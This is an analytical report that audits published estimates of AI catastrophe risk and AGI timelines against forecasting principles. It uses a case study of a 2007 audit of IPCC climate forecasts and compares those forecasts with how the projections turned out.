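# Auditing Published Estimates of AI Risk and AI Timelines Against Forecasting Standards

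## The estimates in circulation and what it means to audit them

A forecast is a statement about the future that is precise enough for people to check later. Most published forecasts about AI estimate either when it will match or surpass people at most kinds of work, or how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. Academics, companies, forecasting platforms and private individuals publish these estimates, and governments, companies and donors consider them when making decisions. The estimates vary enormously. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, put the chance of an AI catastrophe below 0.01% in 2024. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who writes on AI safety, puts it above 99.9%.

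A *timeline* is an estimate of when AI will reach a stated level of capability. That level is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most or all human cognitive work, though forecasters' exact definitions differ. *P(doom)* is the informal name for a person's probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The term began as shorthand among AI researchers and online "rationalists", and spread in 2023, when well-known scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton began to warn about AI in public. *Superforecasters* are people who were among the most accurate in past forecasting tournaments. They are generalists who earned their records on shorter-term questions, many of them geopolitical.

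### Probabilities and dates

A timeline and a P(doom) are different types of output. A forecaster might spread 100 points over the coming years according to how likely AGI is to arrive in each, keeping some for "never". The *median date* is the year in which the running total reaches 50. A *probability* needs a deadline, or horizon, and equals the percentage of points that fall before it. Two people can share a median of 2040 while one gives 5% to AGI before 2030 and the other gives 30%. Their shared median would not help a minister who is deciding this year whether to fund an emergency plan and wants to know which of them to believe.

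A median arrival year can mislead if it leaves out the chance that AGI never arrives. In the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% probability that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The panel's headline gives 2050 without the condition. Multiplying by 0.8 gives overall chances of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which puts the year with an even chance of AGI somewhere around 2057. This figure is rough, since it combines the medians of separate answers and perhaps no single expert holds exactly that view.

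A P(doom) estimate has more details that can be lost when others repeat it. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, wrote on X that AI could kill all humans, adding "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." The headline of CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) omits the decade. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted the post in full but a few lines later described it as a chance of destruction by 2030, which shortens the decade to about four years. Shendruk's main complaint was that no data support the 10% and that putting a number on a guess makes it seem authoritative.

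People quoting an estimate can confuse the event it covers as easily as the time horizon. In 2023 Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, gave a probability of about 20% for an AI takeover and about 50% for humanity somehow irreversibly ruining its future within ten years of building powerful AI. Either number could be taken for his P(doom), and headlines used the 50%.

### Where the figures come from

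The most quoted numbers come from surveys of AI researchers. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in top AI venues. They asked when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that outperform humans at every task, would arrive and how likely very bad outcomes were. One question, which set no deadline, asked for the probability of AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2% from 1,321 respondents.

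The answers date from 2023, which is a long time ago in this field. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, still treated the survey as the most recent large one in early 2026. The survey's median for HLMI was 2047, 13 years earlier than the median in a survey from the previous year. Estimates also depend a lot on who answers. Before the Harvard event described in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the audience's mean estimate on nearly the same extinction question was 50.5%. The audience had chosen to attend, though the wording also differed slightly and AI had advanced since the survey.

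Newer expert figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public in monthly waves. Its timeline figures date from April and May 2026. The panel's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers a wave that ended in June, in which respondents estimated the probability of a catastrophe directly caused by AI in which more than 10% of people die within five years. The median expert gave 2% by 2100 if AI progress to 2030 is slow, meaning that AI merely assists human workers, and 10% if it is rapid, meaning that AI can match or beat the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks.

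Forecasting tournaments differ from surveys mainly in that organisers score the forecasts, and often have participants debate one another first. The best-known tournament on this subject is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. Its median superforecaster put the probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 0.38%. Lohn (2026) uses this figure in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* to show how little a probability alone conveys about the evidence behind it.

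Metaculus is a crowd platform where anyone can enter a forecast and revise it later, and it displays a running combined estimate. About 1,900 people have forecast its main AGI question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, and in late 2026 the combined estimate was 15 April 2030. A slightly older listing gave 8 November 2030, with a range from March 2028 to October 2036, so the central date moved little compared with the width of that range. On another question, whether humans will be extinct five years after AGI, the combined estimate is 1%, from only 168 forecasters.

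Quantitative timeline models project measurable trends, such as the computing power used to train AI, up to a threshold that the modeller takes to mark AGI. The review by Sarma and colleagues puts the central estimates of models based on computing power in the 2030s. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has since published an update titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All" (10 November 2026). An intelligence explosion is a runaway acceleration in which AI improves AI.

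Step-by-step risk arguments divide a catastrophe into the conditions it would require. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith listed six such conditions, gave each a probability assuming the earlier ones held, and multiplied them to get about 5% by 2070. Carlsmith later raised the estimate to more than 10%.

Other estimates come from statements by individuals, many of them made in the autumn of 2026. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of human extinction at about 50%, though the statement cited there has no time horizon. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Some individuals forecast capabilities instead. In May, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic,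 gave a 60% chance that AI able to build its own successor unaided would arrive by the end of 2028, as *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reports. In November, Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave a provisional 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, in a statement reported by the news site Digg.

Christiano has lately used words rather than numbers. In September, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quoted Christiano as seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November, Christiano described a "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years, Forbes Australia reported. This later statement has a deadline, but nobody could score it without a probability. Irving's probability can't be scored as it stands either, because it has no deadline.

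Estimates have also come from language models. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers the extinction question from the survey by Grace and colleagues. It is unclear how much their answers add to the human estimates, since language models learn from text that people wrote, some of it presumably about P(doom).

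| Kind | Source | Figure | Date of forecast | Event | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey, timeline | Grace and colleagues | 2047 (median) | 2023 | Machines outperform humans at every task | Open |
| Survey, risk | Grace and colleagues | 5% (median), 16.2% (mean) | 2023 | AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None stated |
| Expert panel, timeline | Longitudinal Expert AI Panel | 80%; if so, 2050 (medians) | April–May 2026 | Most panelists agree that AGI exists: AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost | Before 2100 |
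| Expert panel, risk | Longitudinal Expert AI Panel | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid (medians) | May–June 2026 | AI directly causes a catastrophe that kills over 10% of people within five years | By 2100 |
| Tournament | Superforecasters, in Lohn | 0.38% (median) | 2022 | AI causes human extinction | By 2100 |
| Crowd platform, timeline | Metaculus | 15 April 2030 | Late 2026 | Public announcement of a general AI system that passes a set list of tests, including a two-hour adversarial Turing test | Open |
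| Crowd platform, risk | Metaculus | 1% | 2026 | Humans are extinct | Five years after AGI |
| Timeline model | AI Futures Project | 2027 | November 2026 | Intelligence explosion | Open |
| Step-by-step argument | Carlsmith | Over 10% | 2022 | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | By 2070 |
| Individual, risk | Hubinger, in Shendruk | Over 10% | September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Within a decade |
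| Individual, risk | Christiano | "High risk" | November 2026 | AI takeover | Within three years |
| Individual, timeline | Clark, in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* | 60% | May 2026 | AI able to build its own successor autonomously | By the end of 2028 |
| Individual, timeline | Legg | 65% (provisional) | November 2026 | "Minimal AGI" | Before 2028 |
| Language models | *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* | 10% | 2026 | Same as the survey's risk question | None stated |

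Much of the spread in the table may therefore reflect different questions rather than disagreement. The 1% on Metaculus is conditional on AGI and covers the five years after it arrives, while the superforecasters' 0.38% runs to 2100 and includes the possibility that AGI never comes. A person could consistently accept both estimates. They could also accept both the survey's 5% and the 0.38% if they thought permanent disempowerment was much more likely than extinction.

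### Checking the result and checking the method

An *outcome check* compares forecasts with what then happened, and people have begun to make these checks for near-term AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored several groups' forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, looked at a survey of forecasts for 2025 and found that people who expected HLMI by 2030 did about as well as people who expected it later.

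Outcomes are nearly useless for checking forecasts of an AI catastrophe. If AI caused human extinction, nobody would be left to score the forecasts, so a forecaster who gives 1% will score well in every future where scoring is possible. Survival would also be only weak evidence about which forecasts were better. Lohn cites a study in which a group of sceptics gave an existential catastrophe from AI a probability of 0.1% and a concerned group gave 25%, a 250-fold difference. Suppose the period passes without a catastrophe. The sceptics had given that outcome 99.9% and the concerned group 75%, so the evidence would favour the sceptics by about 1.33 to 1. Someone who initially thought the two groups equally likely to be right would then give the sceptics a 57% chance. Decisions about AI will have to be made before even this evidence is available.

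A *forecast audit* is a structured check of how closely a forecaster followed stated forecasting principles, carried out by people who did not make the forecast. An auditor can start on the day the forecast is published. An auditor of Hubinger's figure would ask what past cases it started from, whether it is a product of smaller estimates or a single judgment, how Hubinger's earlier forecasts turned out, and where the reasoning can be found. Sarma and colleagues identify a gap that audits would help fill: the field has too few resolved forecasts to measure calibration, and influential models lack independent validation.

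An auditor can also find differences between estimates that no outcome would reveal. Lohn proposes that experts split their confidence three ways, into certainty that the catastrophe will happen, certainty that it will not, and ignorance. An expert with 25% for, 75% against and no ignorance has a probability of 25%. So does an expert with 0.1% for, 0.3% against and 99.6% ignorance, if the probability is calculated only from the shares for and against. Checking their probabilities against the outcome would give both experts the same score, but a policymaker should treat them very differently, because new research could move the second expert's probability to almost any value.

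An audit cannot show that a number is right. Careless guesses sometimes land close and careful forecasts sometimes miss. Nor would a poor result mean that the risk is small, since a badly made estimate of 20% leaves the true figure open in both directions. The case for auditing rests on the principles making forecasts more accurate on average, and the evidence for that comes largely from subjects where researchers could keep score. The standards are:

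- Clear question: the event, deadline and conditions are definite enough for strangers to agree on whether it happened.
- Base rates: the forecaster starts from how often comparable things have happened before.
- Decomposition: the forecaster estimates the parts of a problem and puts them together.
- Tested extrapolation: anyone projecting a trend first tries the method on data that played no part in building it.
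- Combination: several people judge independently before someone merges their answers, for example by taking the median.
- Calibration: events that the forecaster calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, on a record that others can inspect.
- Disclosure: the forecaster publishes the method, data and reasoning, along with any interest in the answer.

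## The forecasting principles, the evidence for them, and an early audit

Most of these standards go back to J. Scott Armstrong, a marketing professor at the Wharton School who spent decades collecting experiments that compared forecasting methods. Armstrong reasoned that managers often can't tell whether a forecast is good, but they can tell whether the forecaster used a reasonable process. *Standards and Practices for Forecasting* (Armstrong, 2001) gives them 139 principles to check, from formulating the problem to using the forecast. The list appeared in a handbook written by 40 researchers and reviewed by another 123 experts.

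Each principle comes with the conditions under which it applies and a rating of the evidence for it. For example, Armstrong recommends breaking a problem into parts when uncertainty is high and the quantity is very large or very small, but not when the parts can't be measured reliably. The evidence for this principle is strong. The principle that forecasts should be independent of politics rests on "common sense", by which Armstrong means that it is hard to imagine things being otherwise. Many others rest on expert opinion. By 2007 the list had 140 principles. Green and Armstrong (2007) counted 31 with strong empirical support in *Global Warming*, an audit of climate forecasts. A count of violations therefore doesn't show whether a forecaster ignored well-tested findings or only sensible advice.

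Armstrong didn't expect anyone to need all 139 principles at once. Nearly all of them depend on the situation, so Armstrong thought a book on the five principles of successful forecasters would be misleading. Forecasters rarely use the list, so AI forecasters would not be unusual if they neglected it too. When Armstrong presented early versions at two conferences, respondents agreed with the vast majority of the principles but reported that practitioners followed few of them. Armstrong and Green report in *Forecasting Methods and Principles* that a review of 17 forecasting textbooks found that the typical one mentioned only 19% of the principles.

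### What "conservative" means

In *Golden Rule of Forecasting*, Armstrong, Green and Graefe (2015) tried to reduce this body of advice to one rule, "be conservative", and listed 28 guidelines for following it. They defined a conservative forecast as one that is consistent with cumulative knowledge about the present and the past, including knowledge about which forecasting methods have worked in similar situations.

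The three authors at first took a conservative forecast to be one that predicts little change, as most people would, but they gave up that idea because it led to contradictions. If a poor country has just removed many of its trade barriers, they argue, a forecaster shouldn't lower its growth forecast out of caution, because what is known about trade points to faster growth. A company that cuts the price of its baked beans by 20% shouldn't forecast unchanged sales. Their example closest to AI is Moore's law, the observation that computer performance doubles roughly every two years. The trend had held for more than half a century when they wrote, and they saw reason to expect its causes to persist. Forecasting a slowdown without strong evidence that those causes had changed would not have been conservative in their sense.

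So the rule doesn't favour late dates for AGI or low probabilities of catastrophe. Armstrong and colleagues want evidence for any claim that things are different now, including the claim that AI is too new for the past to matter. They blame the belief that things are different now for investors' losses in bubbles from Dutch tulips to dot-com stocks.

This flexibility makes an auditor's work harder. Anyone can measure how far a forecast departs from no change, but two well-informed auditors could disagree about whether cumulative knowledge calls for that departure. Goodwin (2015), in *Is a more liberal approach to conservatism needed in forecasting?*, warned that the word itself might also lead to misunderstandings. In the same journal issue, Soyer and Hogarth (2015), in *The golden rule of forecasting*, described the approach as mainly extrapolating from the present, which is narrower than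 the definition.

### The evidence for each guideline

To test the guidelines, Armstrong and colleagues looked for experiments that compared forecasts made in line with a guideline against forecasts made in some less conservative way. They found 109 papers, 70 of which reported how much the error changed. They also wrote to the researchers whose work they cited in order to check their summaries, and 84% of those they could reach replied. These are the results for the guidelines that matter most to AI estimates:

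| Guideline | Papers | Papers with an effect size | Average cut in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break the problem into parts | 17 | 9 | 35% |
| Use structured analogies | 3 | 3 | 57% |
| Combine independent forecasts from several judges | 18 | 10 | 15% |
| Combine forecasts from different methods | 15 | 14 | 15% |
| Avoid unaided judgment | 2 | 1 | 45% |
| Ask judges to write reasons against their forecasts | 2 | 1 | 8% |
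| Modify the trend if the series is variable or unstable | 8 | 8 | 12% |
| Modify the trend if the forecast reaches further ahead than the data reach back | 1 | 1 | 43% |
| Disclose data and methods fully | 1 | 0 | Unknown |
| Conceal the purpose of the forecast from the forecaster | 0 | 0 | Unknown |
| Pretest questions and vary their wording | 0 | 0 | Unknown |

Decomposition is among the most widely tested of these. In three experiments, MacGregor had people estimate uncertain quantities, such as how many pieces of mail the US Postal Service handled in a year. Some estimated the total directly, while others estimated its components, which MacGregor averaged across people and multiplied together. Estimating the components cut the median error by 36%, 50% and 67%. In another study, seven teams of experts forecast how long projects would take, and adding up estimates for the parts gave errors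 49% smaller than estimating the whole.

Structured analogies reduced error by 57% on average, the largest effect of any guideline measured by more than one paper. An organiser asks five to 20 experts to list similar past situations, rate how similar each one is and report how it turned out. The forecast is the most common outcome among the experts' top-rated cases. Green and Armstrong tried this on eight conflicts, including union disputes, takeover battles and threats of war. Unaided experts did little better than chance at predicting what the parties would decide. Using analogies cut the error by 25% compared with guessing, and by 39% among experts who could think of at least two analogies. The 57% average is so high partly because of weak evidence from a study of software costs, in which only two teams recalled similar projects. Their errors were 82% smaller than those of the five teams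 that didn't.

Combining several people's forecasts has a smaller but better-supported effect. In seven studies with 4 to 79 experts, the combined forecast had an average error 12% lower than the typical expert's. This doesn't show that combining beats the best expert, but people seldom know beforehand who the best expert is. Armstrong and colleagues recommend asking 8 to 12 people who differ in their knowledge and likely biases, and having them answer anonymously without meeting face to face.

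The only evidence for disclosure is a study of election polls, which found a correlation of 0.51 between how fully pollsters reported their methods and how accurate their polls were. Careful pollsters may be both more accurate and more open, so this doesn't show that disclosure made the polls better. A better reason for disclosure is that it lets other people find mistakes. One researcher found errors in the same standard forecasting formula in 23 books and articles, most of which had been peer reviewed.

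Seven of the 28 guidelines had no supporting evidence, including all three on bias: conceal the forecast's purpose, test several hypotheses and methods, and have forecasters sign ethics statements. Armstrong and colleagues defend them as logical consequences of their rule. That may be right, but it gives an auditor little evidence to rely on when a forecaster's money or reputation depends on the answer.

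On average, following a guideline cut error by 31%. Equivalently, breaking one raised error by 44%, a figure Green, Armstrong and Graefe have often repeated. The 44% figure gives each guideline equal weight, so one that rests on a single paper counts as much as one that rests on fourteen. When they weighted the results by the number of papers for each type of method, the increase in error was 32%. The effects cannot simply be added together, because the experiments tested guidelines one at a time and several of them overlap. For instance, combining judges and combining methods both rely on errors cancelling out.

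### From quantities to probabilities of catastrophe

Armstrong and colleagues write that the guidelines improve accuracy for any subject and any time horizon, but their evidence is narrower. In *Golden Rule of Forecasting*, a working draft of the same article, Armstrong, Green and Graefe (2014) wrote that they were concerned with point forecasts (single best guesses of a quantity) and did not address uncertainty. Goodwin called for research on whether the guidelines suit forecasts given as probabilities or ranges. Green, Armstrong and Graefe (2015) called this suggestion sensible in *Golden rule of forecasting rearticulated*, a reply to critics.

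The distinction matters because a percentage cut in error has no obvious meaning for the probability of a single event. If the post office handled 100 billion items and someone guessed 130 billion, the guess was 30% too high, and a better method might cut the error to 20%. But if someone gives a 5% probability to an AI catastrophe by 2100, there will be no true percentage to compare it with, only the fact that the catastrophe happened or didn't.

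The horizons are different too. Most of the experiments concern next month's sales, the coming election, the length of a software project or the like, and some used almanac questions whose answers were already in print. The longest forecasts in the collection include ten-year population projections for 100 counties in North Carolina, where combining several models cut the average error from 9.5% to 5.8%. Carlsmith's estimate of AI risk covered nearly half a century. Counties, elections and sales campaigns also have many predecessors, and experts could name similar cases even for the threats of war in the analogy study.

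Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, has done more than anyone to fill the gap in evidence on probability forecasts. In an early study, he collected tens of thousands of forecasts over about 20 years from 284 people whose work included commenting or advising on politics and economics. According to Green and Armstrong's summary, the experts barely outperformed non-experts, if at all, and neither group did well against simple rules.

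From 2011 to 2015, Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and their colleagues looked for ways to improve forecasts by running the Good Judgment Project, a team in forecasting tournaments that the US intelligence community sponsored. Thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for geopolitical events. The researchers scored them with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better. They randomly assigned volunteers to receive training or not, and to work alone or in teams. Less than an hour of training in habits such as starting from base rates and averaging several estimates improved scores by 6% to 11%. People in teams also forecast more accurately than people working alone. The teams worked online and each member entered a separate forecast, so this result need not conflict with Armstrong's advice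 against meetings.

The tournaments also showed that the most accurate forecasters revised their probabilities often and in small steps. The evidence that this habit improves accuracy is weaker than the evidence for training and teams, because nobody assigned people to update often, and good forecasters may simply follow the news more closely. An auditor can still check whether a published estimate has been revised as the field changed.

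These results show that some of the principles work for probabilities. They don't show whether the principles work for distant or unprecedented events, because most of the tournament questions resolved within about a year and concerned familiar types of event, such as elections, treaties and military clashes.

Whether a forecasting principle applies to unprecedented events depends on whether the reason it works still holds for them. For averaging, part of the reason does. Suppose two people give an event probabilities of 10% and 50%, and it doesn't happen. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.01 and 0.25, which average 0.13. The mean of their forecasts, 30%, scores 0.09. Had the event happened, the mean would have scored 0.49, again better than the two people's average of 0.53. This follows from the mathematics of squared errors and holds for any event, but averaging doesn't correct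 a mistake that both people share. Decomposition has no such guarantee. Under Armstrong's own conditions, multiplying parts together helps when forecasters can estimate each part better than the whole, and nobody has shown that they can do so for an AI catastrophe. Structured analogies depend on finding past cases that are similar enough.

### The dispute over the checklist

Several forecasting researchers thought Armstrong and colleagues had claimed too much. Fildes and Petropoulos (2015), in *Is there a golden rule?*, accepted the main ideas as advice for the average situation but objected to applying them automatically. They argued that no extrapolation method can handle every problem and that simple rules don't work without reference to the data. In one of their two counter-examples, which used a regression model, the checklist's recommended adjustment made the forecast needlessly inaccurate.

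Green and colleagues replied that the counter-examples mostly favoured their rule. The most accurate extrapolation method that Fildes and Petropoulos tested damps trends, meaning that it shrinks a projected trend as it extends further ahead. The checklist would generally recommend this method, which also beat the next-best one on all eight types of data in the test. Green and colleagues accepted one further study as evidence against a guideline, which raised their count of opposing papers from three to four, compared with 102 in support. They conceded that following the rule might not help with every problem, but said forecasters could expect it to help.

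The two sides disagreed less than their exchange suggests. Fildes and Petropoulos had already granted that the guidelines suit the average case, and a method that works better on average can still be the wrong one for a particular forecast. The main disagreement was over how much authority a checklist should have. Armstrong and colleagues want clients to send back any forecast that violates a guideline, and to reject one outright if they can't tell whether the forecaster complied. An average improvement justifies asking forecasters to explain why they departed from a guideline, but not assuming that every departure is a mistake.

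The checklist draws on Everette Gardner's research on damping, but he objected to three of its guidelines on trends. One is to be cautious when projecting further into the future than the data reach into the past. The evidence for it comes from a single study of sales of new pharmaceutical products. Green and colleagues answered that the logic was compelling anyway, since nobody should have much confidence in a forecast of dramatic change 50 years ahead that rests on five years of data. They are probably right, but anyone who uses the guideline to mark down an AI timeline should present it as an argument rather than a measurement.

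Soyer and Hogarth pointed out that failing to forecast a rare disaster can have dire consequences. Green and colleagues replied that forecasters should supply unbiased estimates and leave decision-makers to weigh the costs and benefits of acting. They rejected the view that a possible apocalypse makes scientific forecasting irrelevant. They have a fair point that a frightening outcome doesn't excuse a careless forecast. But the experiments they collected don't include forecasts of unprecedented disasters, so their confidence that the checklist would improve such forecasts goes beyond their data.

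Armstrong and Green later took a stricter position, declaring in *Forecasting Methods and Principles* that multiple regression, data mining and neural networks are unsuited to forecasting. An auditor who took this literally would fail a timeline model for containing a multiple regression, regardless of how accurate its predictions had been.

### The 2007 climate audit

The best-known use of the principles on a forecast of global importance came in 2007, when Green and Armstrong audited the work of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science. Stewart and Glantz had tried something similar in 1985, when they reviewed a 1978 study by the US National Defense University. That study concluded, mainly from 19 experts' replies to a survey, that the climate of the next 20 years would resemble the past. Stewart and Glantz criticised its forecasting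 methods but couldn't check its figures, because the organisers said they had destroyed the raw data.

Green and Armstrong first asked 240 experts where to find the most credible long-term forecasts of global temperature. Of the 42 who named a source, 30 named the IPCC's 2007 report. The report's forecasts are in Chapter 10, but Green and Armstrong audited Chapter 8, which evaluates the climate models, because they found it the most informative about how the panel arrived at its forecasts.

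The two were the only raters. Each read the chapter before they discussed it, then spent about an hour rating it with audit software that both had helped develop. The scale ran from +2, for procedures consistent with a principle, to −2, for failure to comply. A rater could also mark a principle as irrelevant or the information as insufficient. Their average ratings were −1.37 and −1.35. They then went through their differences, averaging some ratings and dropping others where the chapter was too vague.

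They judged 127 of the 140 principles relevant but found too little information to rate the chapter on 38 of these, leaving 89. By their count, the chapter violated 72 of the 89, with 60 clear violations and 12 "apparent" ones, where at least one rater had doubts. Later retellings changed the meaning of this result. In 2015 Armstrong and colleagues wrote that the forecasts violated 72 of "the 89 relevant forecasting principles", as though the 38 unrated principles had never applied. The 72 violations are 81% of the rated principles but 57% of those judged relevant, and the chapter might have passed or failed on the other 38.

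Some of the violations sound serious, such as not comparing the track records of different methods. Others have little to do with the accuracy of a climate model, such as not testing whether clients understood the methods. The audit counted each violation once. Green and Armstrong did say that no process could produce valid forecasts without four of the principles: consider whether the thing can be forecast at all, keep methods simple, don't build a model by fitting it to past data, and test it on data that played no part in building it. They recorded a clear violation of the principle on fitting, but also wrote that it was unclear to them how far the models were based on sound data or had been tested against it. The principles they could not rate included "Decompose the problem into parts", although climate models represent the atmosphere, oceans and ice as separate components.

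The close match between the two average ratings is weak evidence that the ratings were reliable. Similar averages can hide disagreements on individual principles, and two people who built the instrument and wrote the paper together are likely to read a chapter the same way. Green and Armstrong knew more raters would help. They published their ratings and invited others to repeat the exercise, but nobody had done so by the time the paper appeared.

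They concluded that the panel's forecasts were not scientific and amounted to "the opinions of scientists transformed by mathematics". They wrote that claims of warming had "no more credence than saying that it will get colder". Based on earlier research on uncertain situations, they also thought that a forecast of no change would be more accurate than current predictions. They added that nobody knew enough to make useful long-term forecasts, and that they weren't predicting a stable climate themselves.

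The ratings could support a complaint that the panel had ignored research on forecasting. None of the chapter's 788 references had any apparent connection with forecasting methods, which suggests that its authors weren't drawing on that research. But rating the panel's procedures can't establish whether warming is more likely than cooling.

RealClimate, a blog by climate scientists, responded while the audit was circulating online, in a post evidently written by Gavin Schmidt, a climate modeller at NASA. Schmidt wrote that the panel's projections had already proved better than a forecast of no change. He added that the models had passed tests on data not used to tune them, including the climate of the last ice age and the effects of the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo, which modellers had forecast in advance. According to Schmidt, the auditors had wrongly assumed that the models base their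 projections on past temperature changes. They also seemed to have read only one chapter of the report and spoken to none of the roughly 20 groups that build climate models.

Much of the post was mockery. Schmidt rated the auditors on six invented principles and announced an average of −1.66, though the six scores average −1.33. But the complaint that they had read only one chapter was serious. In a passage quoted in Skeptical Science's *Lessons from Past Climate Predictions*, the report stated that temperature projections from the previous two decades had broadly agreed with later observations, and referred readers to Chapter 1 for the evidence. Green and Armstrong had said that a track record was missing, but part of it was outside the chapter they had chosen.

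### How the projections turned out

In 2020, Hausfather, Drake and colleagues published *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, which systematically compared projections published since 1970 with the temperatures that followed, up to 2017. Schmidt was a co-author, so the check did not come from a neutral party, but the team published its code and data.

They gave each projection a skill score that compares it with the auditors' preferred benchmark, a forecast of no change. A score of 1 means the projection matched observations perfectly, 0 means it did no better than the benchmark, and a negative score means it did worse. For instance, one of the scenarios that James Hansen and colleagues published in 1988 overestimated the warming by about 54% and scored 0.48.

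The 17 projections in the main analysis averaged 0.69, and none scored below zero. Ten projected warming consistent with observations, four projected too much and three too little. Some of the misses had little to do with the climate models, because modellers also have to assume how quickly greenhouse gases and other influences on the climate will change, which depends on human behaviour. When Hausfather and colleagues assessed the warming in each projection relative to the influences it had assumed, 14 of the 17 were consistent with observations.

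The projections in the 2007 report, which Green and Armstrong audited, scored 0.56, with an uncertainty range from 0.35 to 0.92. The whole range lies above zero, so the projections beat a forecast of no change over the eleven years tested. Hausfather and colleagues left this result out of their main analysis because eleven years is too short a period to draw many useful conclusions, and it should carry less weight than the results for older projections. Those projections cover up to 40 years and also beat a forecast of no change. The ones in the three earlier IPCC reports scored 0.63, 0.73 and 0.81.

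Forecasts that scored near the bottom of the auditors' scale went on to beat the alternative that the auditors thought more accurate. One possible reason is that the experiments behind the principles compare methods with one another. A forecast whose error is 44% larger because it broke a guideline may still be far better than assuming that nothing will change. Another possible reason is that the case for expecting warming came mostly from physics, and the auditors gave the panel little credit for that. They might have given it credit under the definition of "conservative" that Armstrong and colleagues adopted eight years later, which says that damping a trend isn't conservative when well-supported and persistent causes lie behind it. A climate scientist would say that rising greenhouse gases are such a cause. Armstrong and colleagues didn't draw that conclusion, and in 2015 they still called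 the panel's methods invalid.

The principles may still be useful. The panel might have made better forecasts by following more of them, and one case can't overturn a hundred experiments. But the case does show that a low compliance score is not evidence that a forecast is wrong. A low score removes one reason to trust the forecast, and how much trust should remain depends on what other support the forecast has. Climate modellers could also rely on physical laws and long records of observations. People who estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe have much less of either, so a bad audit should reduce confidence in their figures more than it should have reduced confidence in the climate panel's.

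## Whether the forecast event is clearly defined

An auditor can check the wording of a forecast without knowing anything about AI. A clear question needs an event, a deadline, and resolution criteria, which are written rules that let strangers decide whether the event has happened. The forecaster should also have tried more than one wording to see whether the answer changes. Studies of AI forecasts show that different ways of asking can change an answer by decades, or by a factor of several hundred thousand.

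### Capability, deployment and effects

Sarma and colleagues separate three stages that people treat as one when they discuss the arrival of AGI. First, a system with the capability exists, perhaps only inside the company that built it. Then people build it into widely used products and everyday work. Finally, it has measurable effects on productivity, employment or national security. Computer scientists usually forecast the first stage and economists the last. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour before 2045 can therefore both be right if the effects take 15 years to appear.

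A delay of that length has a precedent. In US manufacturing, productivity gains came two to four decades after factories began to adopt electricity. AI may spread faster, because people can use it over the internet without rebuilding anything, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months.

People who forecast both AI capabilities and their effects often expect the effects to be small relative to the advances in capabilities. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a study by the Forecasting Research Institute and others, surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, accurate forecasters and the public. The median respondent in each group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 but only a small decline in labour force participation, about as large as demographic change alone would produce. Economists, on average, gave a 14% probability to a "rapid" scenario,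 in which AI surpasses people at many cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Even in that scenario, the median economist expected the US economy to grow 3.5% a year, which would make it about 25% larger in 2050 than in the main forecast.

The superforecasters' answers in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament were further apart. Their median forecast put a 50% chance on "advanced AI" by 2060, meaning a single system that could pass a two-hour Turing test and several other tests. In a survey after the tournament, they put a 13% chance on AGI by 2070, defined as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour or an equally profound transformation. They put the chance of world output exceeding its previous record by 15% in a single year by 2070 at under 4%. As *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* points out, the superforecasters evidently thought the tests were a lower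 bar than economic transformation. A journalist could report any of these answers as the superforecasters' view of when AGI will arrive.

The definition also affects which policies people recommend. Sarma and colleagues describe wargames in 2024 in which participants' policy recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much warning they expected.

### Two dates from one survey

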